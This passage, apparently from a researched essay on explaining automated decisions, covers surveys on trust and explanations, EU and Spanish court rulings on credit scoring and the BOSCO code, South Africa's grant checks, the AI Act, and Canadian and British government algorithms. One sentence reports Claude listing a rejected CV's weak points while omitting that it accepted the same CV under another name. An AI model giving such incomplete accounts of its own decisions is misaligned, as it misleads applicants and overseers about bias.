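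Van der Veer and colleagues' two juries had only 36 members in total, too few to represent a country, and they voted very differently on hiring. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle option, while Manchester's jurors split equally among all three. But the juries voted similarly in the other three situations, and their members were much better informed than people answering an online survey.

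Both the slider and the juries were also designed on the assumption that explanations reduce accuracy. The jury organisers chose the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, not to match real systems. According to Busuioc, simple models match the accuracy of the reoffending tool COMPAS, which suggests that explanations in criminal justice may require little or no loss of accuracy. A government should check whether the trade-off exists before asking the public how to make it.

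### The people who depend on the decision

Averages also don't show whose opinions they include. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a survey of 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about a different trade-off, in which an AI program would decide welfare applications faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

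On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision a week sooner, and Britons would accept 5. The normal wait was eight weeks in the American survey and four in the British one, so a week was a larger share of the British wait. In both surveys, people accepted about 0.2 points more wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in waiting time. A third survey, which asked Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs, also found a rate of 0.2.

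Benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by almost 6 points in both countries. When asked to answer as a claimant would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in the United Kingdom, even though the British participants could earn a bonus for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were too low in the United States but not significantly wrong in the United Kingdom. A minister who consults the general public about a welfare system could therefore misjudge claimants' views, even if the public sincerely tries to speak for them.

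Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preference between AI and humans. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Society, to which two of the study's authors belong, states that the information slightly increased trust. The published analysis reports only the effect on preferences, so the safest conclusion is that the right of appeal made little or no difference.

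That may be a sensible reaction, since few of the Arkansas residents who appealed without knowing the reasons for their cuts had won. An appeal is more useful with an explanation, but Dong and colleagues did not offer the two together. A version of the survey with four groups (appeal only, explanation only, both, and neither) would show whether an explanation makes people value an appeal more.

The surveys also link accuracy to trust in government. In the United Kingdom, people's expected trust correlated more strongly with changes in the AI's error rate (about 0.4) than with changes in its speed (about 0.2). The researchers told participants the error rate, but real claimants seldom know it, so their trust may depend more on how the office treats them and explains its decisions.

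### Lower demands on human deciders

People ask for less explanation when a human makes a decision than when an algorithm does. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with about 200 people each. Half the participants read about a human expert and half about an algorithm doing the same job. All rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information.

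| Job | Demand for transparency, human | Demand for transparency, algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a convicted car thief would reoffend | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Screening video interviews for a job | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Diagnosing illness from scans | 5.43 | 5.77 |

People did want explanations from humans, with all ratings above the midpoint of 4, but they wanted them less than from algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people overestimate how well they understand other humans. To test this, they asked participants to rate how well they understood how a radiologist or an algorithm diagnoses osteoarthritis from MRI images. Participants then wrote out the process step by step, typing "GAP" wherever they did not know something, and rated their understanding again.

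People first rated their understanding of the radiologist at 4.17 and of the algorithm at 3.23. After they tried to write the steps down, the ratings fell to 3.11 and 2.72. Most of the radiologist's apparent advantage had disappeared, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance.

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume that the expert does it the same way. Another group first had to list ways they differed from a radiologist, and their initial rating for the radiologist was only 3.25, about the same as for the algorithm.

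Reasons about the individual case raised the German fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones, perhaps partly because people feel they understand a human decision without any explanation. If so, trust could fall when software replaces an official even if the new process is no harder to understand, because people may notice for the first time that they do not know how the decision is made.

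### When extra trust is unwarranted

The experiment with the German letters suggests that trust is an unreliable measure of how informative an explanation is, because even an empty reason made decisions seem fairer. Saying that the authority followed the applicable regulations tells the applicant nothing, since every authority is supposed to do that. Yet this statement raised the perceived fairness of human decisions about half as much as stating the cause did, and of automated decisions about a quarter as much. In the university story, people who read about a human decision rated the empty reason as highly as specific reasons, and higher than the actual rule.

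The Dutch police experiments suggest the same, since every kind of explanation raised trust. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (2024) reports that the mere prospect of an explanation can give people the illusion of understanding how an algorithm works. If so, a link labelled "How we reached this decision" could reassure applicants who never click on it.

In the survey in France, Germany and Italy, explanations made people more willing to delegate mainly by improving their attitude to the systems. Changes in what people believed about the systems played a smaller part. This suggests that people came to like the systems more without learning much that would justify it.

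For trust to be warranted, people have to trust good systems more than bad ones. An explanation helps with this only if it widens the difference:

improvement = (trust in good system − trust in bad system, with explanation) − (trust in good system − trust in bad system, without explanation)

Suppose one welfare model wrongly accuses 5% of the people it flags and another wrongly accuses 40%. People who get no explanation rate their trust in both at 3 on a seven-point scale. A friendly letter that raises both ratings to 4.2 increases average trust by 1.2 points but doesn't help people tell the models apart. A more specific letter that raises trust in the first model to 4.2 and lowers trust in the second to 2 creates a 2.2-point gap between them, while average trust rises by only 0.1. An agency that looked only at the average would choose the friendly letter.

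The German experiment could not measure this, because it varied the reasons and the decision-maker but not whether the decision was right. All its letters were accurate about what had happened in the story. A real explanation can be accurate and still leave out the cause, as when Claude listed the weak points of a rejected applicant's CV without mentioning that it had accepted the same CV under another name. A letter listing those weak points would resemble the best kind in the German experiment, which gave specific facts about the applicant's own case. It would probably make the rejection seem fairer, and so make the applicant less likely to contest it.

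### Imagined refusals and real ones

Vignettes work well for comparing letters, because everything else stays the same, but they are less reliable for predicting what people will do when a decision affects their own lives. In the German experiment, people with children rated the daycare decision slightly lower than others did, by 0.15 points, although none of them had actually lost a place. Dutch parents who had to repay their whole childcare benefit over a small shortfall might well have taken no comfort from a clear and truthful letter.

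One of the few trials with real decisions found no benefit from explanations. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) studied clients of a leading French robo-advisor, an online service that recommends investments according to how much risk a client should take. The researchers randomly chose which clients saw graphs of the factors behind their recommended risk score. The graphs did not increase clients' acceptance of the recommendation or their use of the platform. Whether clients were on a phone and whether it was their first visit predicted acceptance better, although the researchers caution that these links may not be causal.

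Two of the three researchers also conducted the survey in France, Germany and Italy, and that survey did find an effect from explanations. The studies differ in scope as well as realism, since the survey covered six kinds of system and asked about delegation in general. Still, it is telling that the effect was modest when respondents had nothing at stake and absent when clients were deciding how to use their own savings.

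Cadario (2020) describes a smaller piece of contrary evidence, from a test with Google advertisements for an app that uses an algorithm to look for skin cancer. Across 14,013 appearances, people clicked more often when the advertisement briefly explained how the algorithm worked. The test measured real behaviour, but clicking on an advertisement does not commit anyone to accepting a diagnosis.

Existing opinions may matter more than realism. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *‘Just like I thought’* that explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in an AI's recommendations. The officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with their own professional judgement. This gives some protection against a faulty system, but it also means a fair system may not correct a biased officer. Investors probably have firm ideas about their money too, whereas somebody reading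 about a stranger's daycare application has little but the letter to go on. If this is right, explanations will do least for people who already have strong reasons to distrust an institution, such as the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council.

A welfare office could settle much of this by randomly sending real applicants either its usual letter or one with specific reasons, then having independent staff re-examine a sample of the refusals from both groups. If the reasons help people judge their own cases, they should lead wrongly refused applicants to appeal more often and rightly refused applicants to appeal less. If appeals fall equally among wrongly and rightly refused applicants, the reasons are discouraging appeals without helping people recognize wrong decisions.

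## What courts require agencies and companies to explain

Most institutions in these experiments could choose whether to explain a decision, but European Union law often requires an explanation. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about how much that phrase required. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the question in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

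### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified as CK. A mobile phone company in Austria turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had assessed her. The agency had already told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

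An agency could truthfully tell a customer that it gave her age, address and sex equal weight, and still tell her almost nothing about why it refused her a contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency rates each of the three from 0 to 100 and requires an average of at least 70. A customer rated 90 on all three gets the contract. A customer rated 90 for age, 15 for address and 90 for sex averages 65 and is refused. Knowing that the three facts had equal weight would not tell her that her address was the problem.

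In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined to do so. The city held that the agency had explained enough, although it had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

CK then took the city to court, and the judges asked an expert what the agency ought to hand over. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see other scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

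She had good reason to want a check. The information the agency had sent her, including a score, showed very good credit, yet she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was untrue and asked the EU court what the law entitled her to.

The EU court could build on its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. That ruling did not settle how much the agency must explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

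### What counts as meaningful information

In CK's case the court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets that standard.

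The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the agency could say that an address rated 30 or more would have got her the contract, because 90, 30 and 90 average 70. This answers the question "How to be That". The customer can then check whether the agency has her current address, or argue that her neighbourhood should not decide whether she gets a phone.

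CK got only part of what was on the expert's list. The court held that the agency must explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had sent her, and that she could obtain the real assessment through her right to see her own data. But it did not require the agency to show her other people's scores. If an explanation can only be checked against such data, the agency must give them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. A customer who suspects that an explanation is false may therefore have to rely on a regulator or a court to check it.

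Companies often object that some models are too complicated to explain, but the court said that complexity does not release them from the duty to do so. A court order cannot make anyone understand a neural network, but companies can still comply because the method the court suggested does not require that understanding. A company can change one fact about the applicant, run the model again and report what happened, much as Karvonen and Marks did when they changed the names on CVs.

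This approach is weak because the company chooses which changes to report. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that more experience would have got him an interview, but omit that a different name would have too. The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" should rule out such an answer, but the applicant is unlikely to notice the omission. Even without such omissions, some models produce unusable explanations, as Rotterdam's welfare model did.

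### How the court weighed trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The EU court ruled that a country may not decide in advance that a trade secret outweighs a person's right of access. A company that claims a secret has to show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's, case by case.

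Letting a judge read the formula is a sensible answer to the objection, since a judge won't use it to compete with the credit agency. Disclosure to the customer can also stay fairly narrow, because a sentence about her address gives competitors far less than the full scoring table would.

Getting an explanation through the courts is slow, though. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the EU judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision on what she should receive. Few people would go to that much trouble over a phone contract, and a company that expects this can give nearly everyone poor explanations with little risk of being challenged.

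### Spain's fight over the code of BOSCO

Seven months later, Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, the discount was worth €85 a year to someone earning less than €940 a month and €137 to someone earning less than €470. More than half a million people had their applications rejected.

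Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid, had built an app to help people find out whether they qualified. When people used both the app and BOSCO, the results did not always match, according to an account published by LUMSA, a university in Rome. The same kind of check exposed the error in Arkansas, where the inventor of the rules sorted one woman's answers by hand. Civio could see that something was wrong without BOSCO's code, but it could not tell which part of the program was responsible.

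The number of people the fault affected is uncertain. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blames the complicated application process, the software and the lack of information about why people were rejected, but these figures do not show how much each contributed. Many of those who went without never applied, perhaps because of the paperwork or because they had not heard of the discount, so the software cannot have wrongly rejected them.

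Civio asked for the code under Spain's transparency law, which gives rights to everyone, not just people whom a program has refused. The Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) describes the history of the case in its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Transparency council | Release the technical specification and the test results, but not the code |
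| December 2021 | Central administrative court | No code |
| April 2024 | National High Court | No code |
| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Release the code |

The council's compromise was less generous than it looks, because a specification describes what a program is supposed to do, which may differ from what its code does. If a programmer misread the specification, the document could match the law while the program refused people who qualified. Test results would reveal the mistake only if someone had tested the kind of household it affected.

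The lower courts gave intellectual property and security as their main reasons for keeping the code secret. They held that a government can own intellectual property just as a company can. On security, a senior technology official warned that attackers could study the code for an undiscovered weakness and use it to reach records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The first court also cited national defence, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022).

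The danger to personal records is a serious concern, but it comes mainly from the parts of the program that connect to other databases. Civio had offered a way to avoid it by asking for at least the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions there with those in the law. The National High Court also thought the code was unnecessary because anyone refused the discount could challenge the refusal, however the government had reached it. Being able to challenge a refusal helps people who already suspect a mistake, but does little for thousands of others who assume that the computer was right.

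The Supreme Court weighed these interests and ruled for Civio. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the result a landmark victory, and Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls it a turning point. It is unclear whether the government has handed over the code, or whether any wrongly refused household has received its discount as a result. Civio filed its complaint in November 2018, so the program may have changed since then. If the government has not kept the older versions, the current code may not show why BOSCO refused someone seven years earlier.

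The Spanish and EU rulings serve different readers, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Spanish ruling ordered the release of code to Civio, which had people who could read a program and compare it with the law. The EU ruling treated a formula as a poor explanation for CK, who needed a sentence or two about her own case. BOSCO also applies rules that people wrote, so a reader has a good chance of tracing a fault to one place in the code. Civio would learn much less from the code of a program that runs a neural network, because most of what determines its output would be in the weights.

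### A South African grant that counted every deposit as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had a fault that officials and campaigners could describe exactly. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults under 60 without enough money to live on. It pays R370 a month. In June 2026 that was about R45 less than the price of the 14 basic foods listed in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

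To qualify for the grant, an applicant must have an income of no more than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this automatically with the applicant's bank. According to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the check treats all money paid into the account that month as income, whatever it was for. A woman who keeps R700 in her account for a neighbour therefore appears to earn too much to qualify. If a father receives R700 and passes it on to his daughter, the check can count it as income for both of them and exclude them both.

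SASSA also checks applicants against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. These are often out of date, so people can lose the grant because of a job or course that ended long ago. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 research report that estimated old employment data could lead the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. If the bank's information conflicted with the databases, SASSA relied on the bank's.

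Applicants could appeal, but they could not submit any evidence they had not provided when they applied, and the online form had no place for extra documents. The woman with her neighbour's R700 could not send a letter from the neighbour, so she could know exactly why SASSA had refused her and still be unable to do anything about it. At a later hearing, the campaigners said that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This figure is poor evidence of whether the original decisions were right, because the people deciding the appeals saw only the information that had led to the refusals.

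### Fraud prevention, and the court's reply

The National Treasury defended the bank check as a safeguard against fraud and waste. It argued that no other method could prove people's incomes as reliably, and that without the check the state would pay the grant to everyone, including people who did not need it. On this view, an appeal could correct the occasional mistake.

Judge Leonard Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards and that a scheme of this size carries a huge risk of abuse. But the safeguards had to be reasonable and fair, and the judge found that these excluded people entitled to the grant. SASSA itself had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports. Twala also concluded that the government kept using the checks to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold but budgeted for only about 10.5 million.

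That conclusion about motive is in dispute, and the Treasury denied any purpose beyond removing people who did not qualify. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that sued, told Daily Maverick that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget. The check is also weaker against fraud than the Treasury suggested, because people can hide wages by asking for cash, which no bank will report. Yet an honest applicant who borrows R700 through her account loses the grant.

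(The fraud argument can also be an argument for secrecy. Britain, for instance, has withheld the criteria by which it selects benefit claims for review. Secrecy was of little use here because the regulations themselves gave the income limit and announced the bank check.)

In January 2025 Twala struck down both the bank check and the database check. The judge defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes loans and one-off gifts. People would be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online. The regulation had stated that applicants "may not" submit new evidence on appeal, and the judge deleted "not". Government lawyers had already conceded that the appeals were too narrow.

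The campaigners objected to the application form's question about all money received in the past month, including gifts. Twala allowed the question because officials may ask about money that they then do not count, but found fault with the rule applied to the answers. A bank check that looked for regular payments over several months might fit the new definition better, though it still could not distinguish a wage from a cousin's monthly gift.

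The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, as Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026). That figure covers much more than correcting wrongful refusals, because Twala had also told the government to plan for a higher grant and a higher income limit. The appeal judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

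The judges had not ruled by late November 2026. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, about eight million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the ruling. Nearly two years after a court identified the faults and wrote the corrections, the campaigners were still waiting for the government to make them. The obstacles were money and a disagreement about the law, and nobody needed to understand the software any further.

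### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since added a second right to an explanation, in Article 86 of its AI Act. The GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone or that, as in the SCHUFA case, a company bases heavily on a machine's score. It may not cover a decision by an official who reviews a file and then follows the computer's advice, but Article 86 does.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
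|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Can a human have made the decision? | Only if they relied heavily on the automated result | Yes |
| Who has to explain | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The organisation that used the system |
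| What it has to explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

High-risk systems here include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The credit-scoring category, however, exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules people wrote, so Article 86 probably would not help anyone BOSCO refused, or a pupil disputing a grade from a formula like England's. Yet these programs can do as much harm as a neural network, and they are much easier to explain.

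It is also unclear when people can start using the right. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the uses covered by Article 86, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply from August 2026, so a rejected job applicant could argue that she already has the right. The employer could reply that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the chapter on high-risk systems, and that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

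Even if the applicant won that argument, the employer might have little to tell her, because an employer that buys a screening tool depends on the developer for instructions and technical information. The developer's duty to supply them is one of the duties that have been postponed.

### Contesting a decision and repairing the system

If CK gets a proper explanation, she can correct her address, ask for a human review or dispute the refusal. These rights would also have helped the Dutch parents who never learned which document was missing. But the credit agency does not have to check whether addresses predict unpaid phone bills, or look for other customers whose reported scores did not match their real assessments, as happened to her.

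A company could therefore answer the few people who complain, reverse some decisions and leave the system as it is. That could leave out many of the people affected. At one point in the Arkansas dispute, only about one in 20 of the people who had lost hours of care had appealed. Even if good explanations had allowed every appeal to succeed, most of the cuts would still have stood.

Explanations can lead to a repair if someone collects them. If ten refusal letters all mention an address, that is a reason to examine how the model uses addresses. A charity or law firm that sees many cases might notice the pattern, but a single applicant seldom can. This is one reason Civio's right to the code complements CK's right to an explanation of her own case. However, a ministry can comply with a transparency law by releasing faulty code without correcting it.

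Courts can order an institution to find the cause of a failure, but they need a legal basis other than a duty to explain. Each month, between 10% and 15% of the people whom SASSA had approved for the South African grant were not getting their money. Judge Twala ordered the agency to investigate the cause of the delays, produce a plan within four months and carry it out. The order was based on the constitutional right to social assistance, which the state breaches if the money does not arrive, even if it explains the delay well.

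The AI Act has a similar rule for developers. A company that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, which include standards for accuracy and for training data, must correct the system, disable it or withdraw it from use. This rule is closer to a duty to repair than either right to an explanation is. It too has been postponed until December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits.

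## Outside scrutiny of government systems: Canada's visa triage and Britain's benefit reviews

CK knew that a company had refused her, so she could ask why. When a government program only sorts people's files, they may never learn that it exists, and members of parliament, journalists and charities have to ask for them. To judge whether a system treats people rightly, these outsiders need to know its purpose, how often it is wrong about each group, and how the government justifies its rules. Knowing the cause of one decision is of limited use for this. Canada and Britain have both begun to publish some of the information outsiders need.

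### How Canada sorts visa applications

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which many tourists and visiting relatives need. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the program based on the department's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council.

The program is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to an application, each depending on the previous result. It sorts applications into tiers by complexity and, for some, also determines that the applicant meets the eligibility rules. An officer then checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars the applicant, and makes the final decision. The program cannot refuse anyone. Officers do not know its rules or see its analysis, so it is less likely to influence their decisions.

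The council recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. Few of those explanations reach the public. The impact assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about precautions. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written answer. The department's answers put the system at level 2 of 4, a "moderate" impact. In them, the department mentions bias tests, audit trails and logs of overruled results, but much of this material is not public. It gives few details of which facts the program uses or what makes an application complex.

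The department also reported "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because the program only makes positive decisions. That reasoning leaves out delay. If officers use the time saved to process harder applications, everyone waits less. If the department instead employs fewer officers, only routine applicants gain, and a woman in a slower tier may miss her sister's wedding without being refused a visa. Waiting times by tier and nationality would show which is happening.

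### What applicants try to work out

To see how applicants understood their results, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with temporary visas, which contained about 5% of the posts.

One forum user asked about a friend who had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada, with a stopover of about four hours and C$1,500 to spend. According to the refusal letter, his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip, and the user asked whether C$1,500 was not enough. Others compared waiting times. The official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, but one person had received an answer after 270. People also asked whether having an American visa would speed up the process, and a pregnant woman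 asked whether applying again for her parents would hurt their chances later.

Das and colleagues conclude that the official documents make the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants, say little about how nationality affects people's experience, and underrate the harm of waiting. The posts are good evidence that applicants are guessing, but much weaker evidence about the triage program, because officers make all the refusals. Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that condenses files for officers, may matter more here, since immigration lawyers have complained that the refusals that came with it were generic. The man with the stopover needed a letter stating how much money would have been enough, which he could not have learned from a published decision tree.

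Guesswork can also harm later applicants. The researchers suggest that people may tailor or misstate their circumstances to fit what forum users believe, which gives officers more to verify and slows everyone down.

### Canada's register of AI systems

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. They counted the answers in each field, then classified the descriptions by what they revealed about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. One researcher classified the descriptions first and the others discussed the results, so another team might classify some of them differently.

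Government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems. About 21% used personal information, but the entries for another 24% did not specify their data practices. The descriptions focused on efficiency and technical capabilities and seldom covered how staff learn to use a system, how often it is wrong, or when an official should overrule it. For example, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, yet its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag.

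Few entries came with a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had public assessments. Chinook is not listed in the register by name. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is not AI. If that is why it isn't listed, a register of AI will also miss any ordinary software that shapes decisions as much as AI does.

The government presented the register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work, and it is useful as an inventory. A journalist can learn that the border tool exists and ask about it, but she cannot tell from the entry whether the tool is fair.

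### A new model for choosing whom to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit to people who are out of work or on low incomes. Its Targeted Case Reviews check whether claimants are getting too much or too little, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School found the department rechecks more than a million awards a year. Claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, and can lose the benefit if they don't.

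In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose them. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that the model only helps to pick claims and that staff will make every decision. It says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion so far. It also says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system, and it has promised to consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

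The Administrative Fairness Lab objects that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At a million reviews a year, about 790,000 would disturb people whose payments were right. This is a serious burden, but it is also a reason to choose cases better. A method that found errors in 42% of reviews would find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. Whether that would be an improvement depends on which half million people it selected, and an older model gives some reason to worry about that.

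### Uneven flags on requests for advances

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to live on until their first payment. The department once required everyone to attend an appointment first. It later let people apply online, and auditors estimated in 2020 that fraudsters might have taken between £98 million and £147 million in about 18 months. The department then introduced several controls, including a model that scores each request and sends the riskiest to a member of staff.

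Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP itself published a later analysis, covering April 2024 to March 2025, in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It compared how often the model flagged each group and how often those flags were correct. A flag counted as correct if staff then refused the advance. For both measures, a value of 1 means the group's rate was the same as the comparison group's.

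| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

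The model's results were worst for older people. It flagged those aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those flags were much less reliable. The figure for people over 65 is less informative because they made up only 0.1% of the data. The illness result is reassuring and seems to conflict with the earlier concern about disability, but the department warns that a reported illness does not always meet the legal definition of a disability.

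Nationality is harder to judge. Suppose, with invented counts, that the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals, 3 of them correctly. By the ratios in the table, it would flag about 23 of every 1,000 from non-UK nationals, about 7 of them correctly. The department can fairly reply that a flag is about equally reliable for both groups. But 16 of the non-UK requests lead to a needless check, compared with 7 of the UK ones, so an honest non-UK national is more than twice as likely to face one. Both descriptions are accurate, and Amsterdam had to choose between the same two. Amsterdam disclosed counts, but the British department published only ratios, so outsiders cannot work out the real number of needless checks.

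The department concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It reported that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a control sample. Honest people whom the model flagged typically waited one extra day for their money. Staff do not see the score or know that the model sent them the case, and they also receive control cases, so they cannot assume that the person is a suspect. The department admitted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it and measure the disparities again.

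Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department tested. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about the other characteristics, and the department feared that those who had answered would not be typical. These are sound statistical reasons, but they leave race and sex unexamined. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. A follow-up survey of a random sample of applicants might provide some of the missing data.

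### What the department keeps secret

In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published an entry for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in Britain's public register of algorithms. The department withheld 17 fields under an exemption for information that could hinder the prevention of crime. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the department believes fraudsters could use the missing details.

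That is a good reason to withhold the exact inputs and their weights, since someone who knew them could adjust a false claim until it passed. It is a weaker reason to withhold the model's name or how often the department uses it. Error rates by group are safer to publish, but a fraudster could still learn from the table that claims reporting an illness attract fewer flags. The department published that figure anyway, which suggests it thought the risk acceptable.

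(Secrecy about scale is also incomplete. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of the people over 65, so if it flagged them 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, it flagged at most about 2% of the younger group.)

One alternative is to let a watchdog examine the classified evidence. In 2026 the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information at the department and closed the case, satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is better than no scrutiny, but other inputs can be proxies for nationality, and the ratio of 2.27 shows that the model still flagged foreigners more often. The IMA may have had a good answer to this, but readers cannot judge it because the evidence is classified.

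Britain's register has grown. Parker's *AI in the public sector* counted only nine entries some years after the government created the standard in 2021. By April 2026 there were 125, according to Trendall. But when a department withholds a field, people lack the complaint and enforcement routes they have for an ordinary freedom-of-information request.

Ordinary questions can also produce narrow answers. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The reply may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to staff for a check before payment. But a reader who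 knew nothing else could easily conclude that the department used no model to detect fraud.

### Justifying the system instead of the decision
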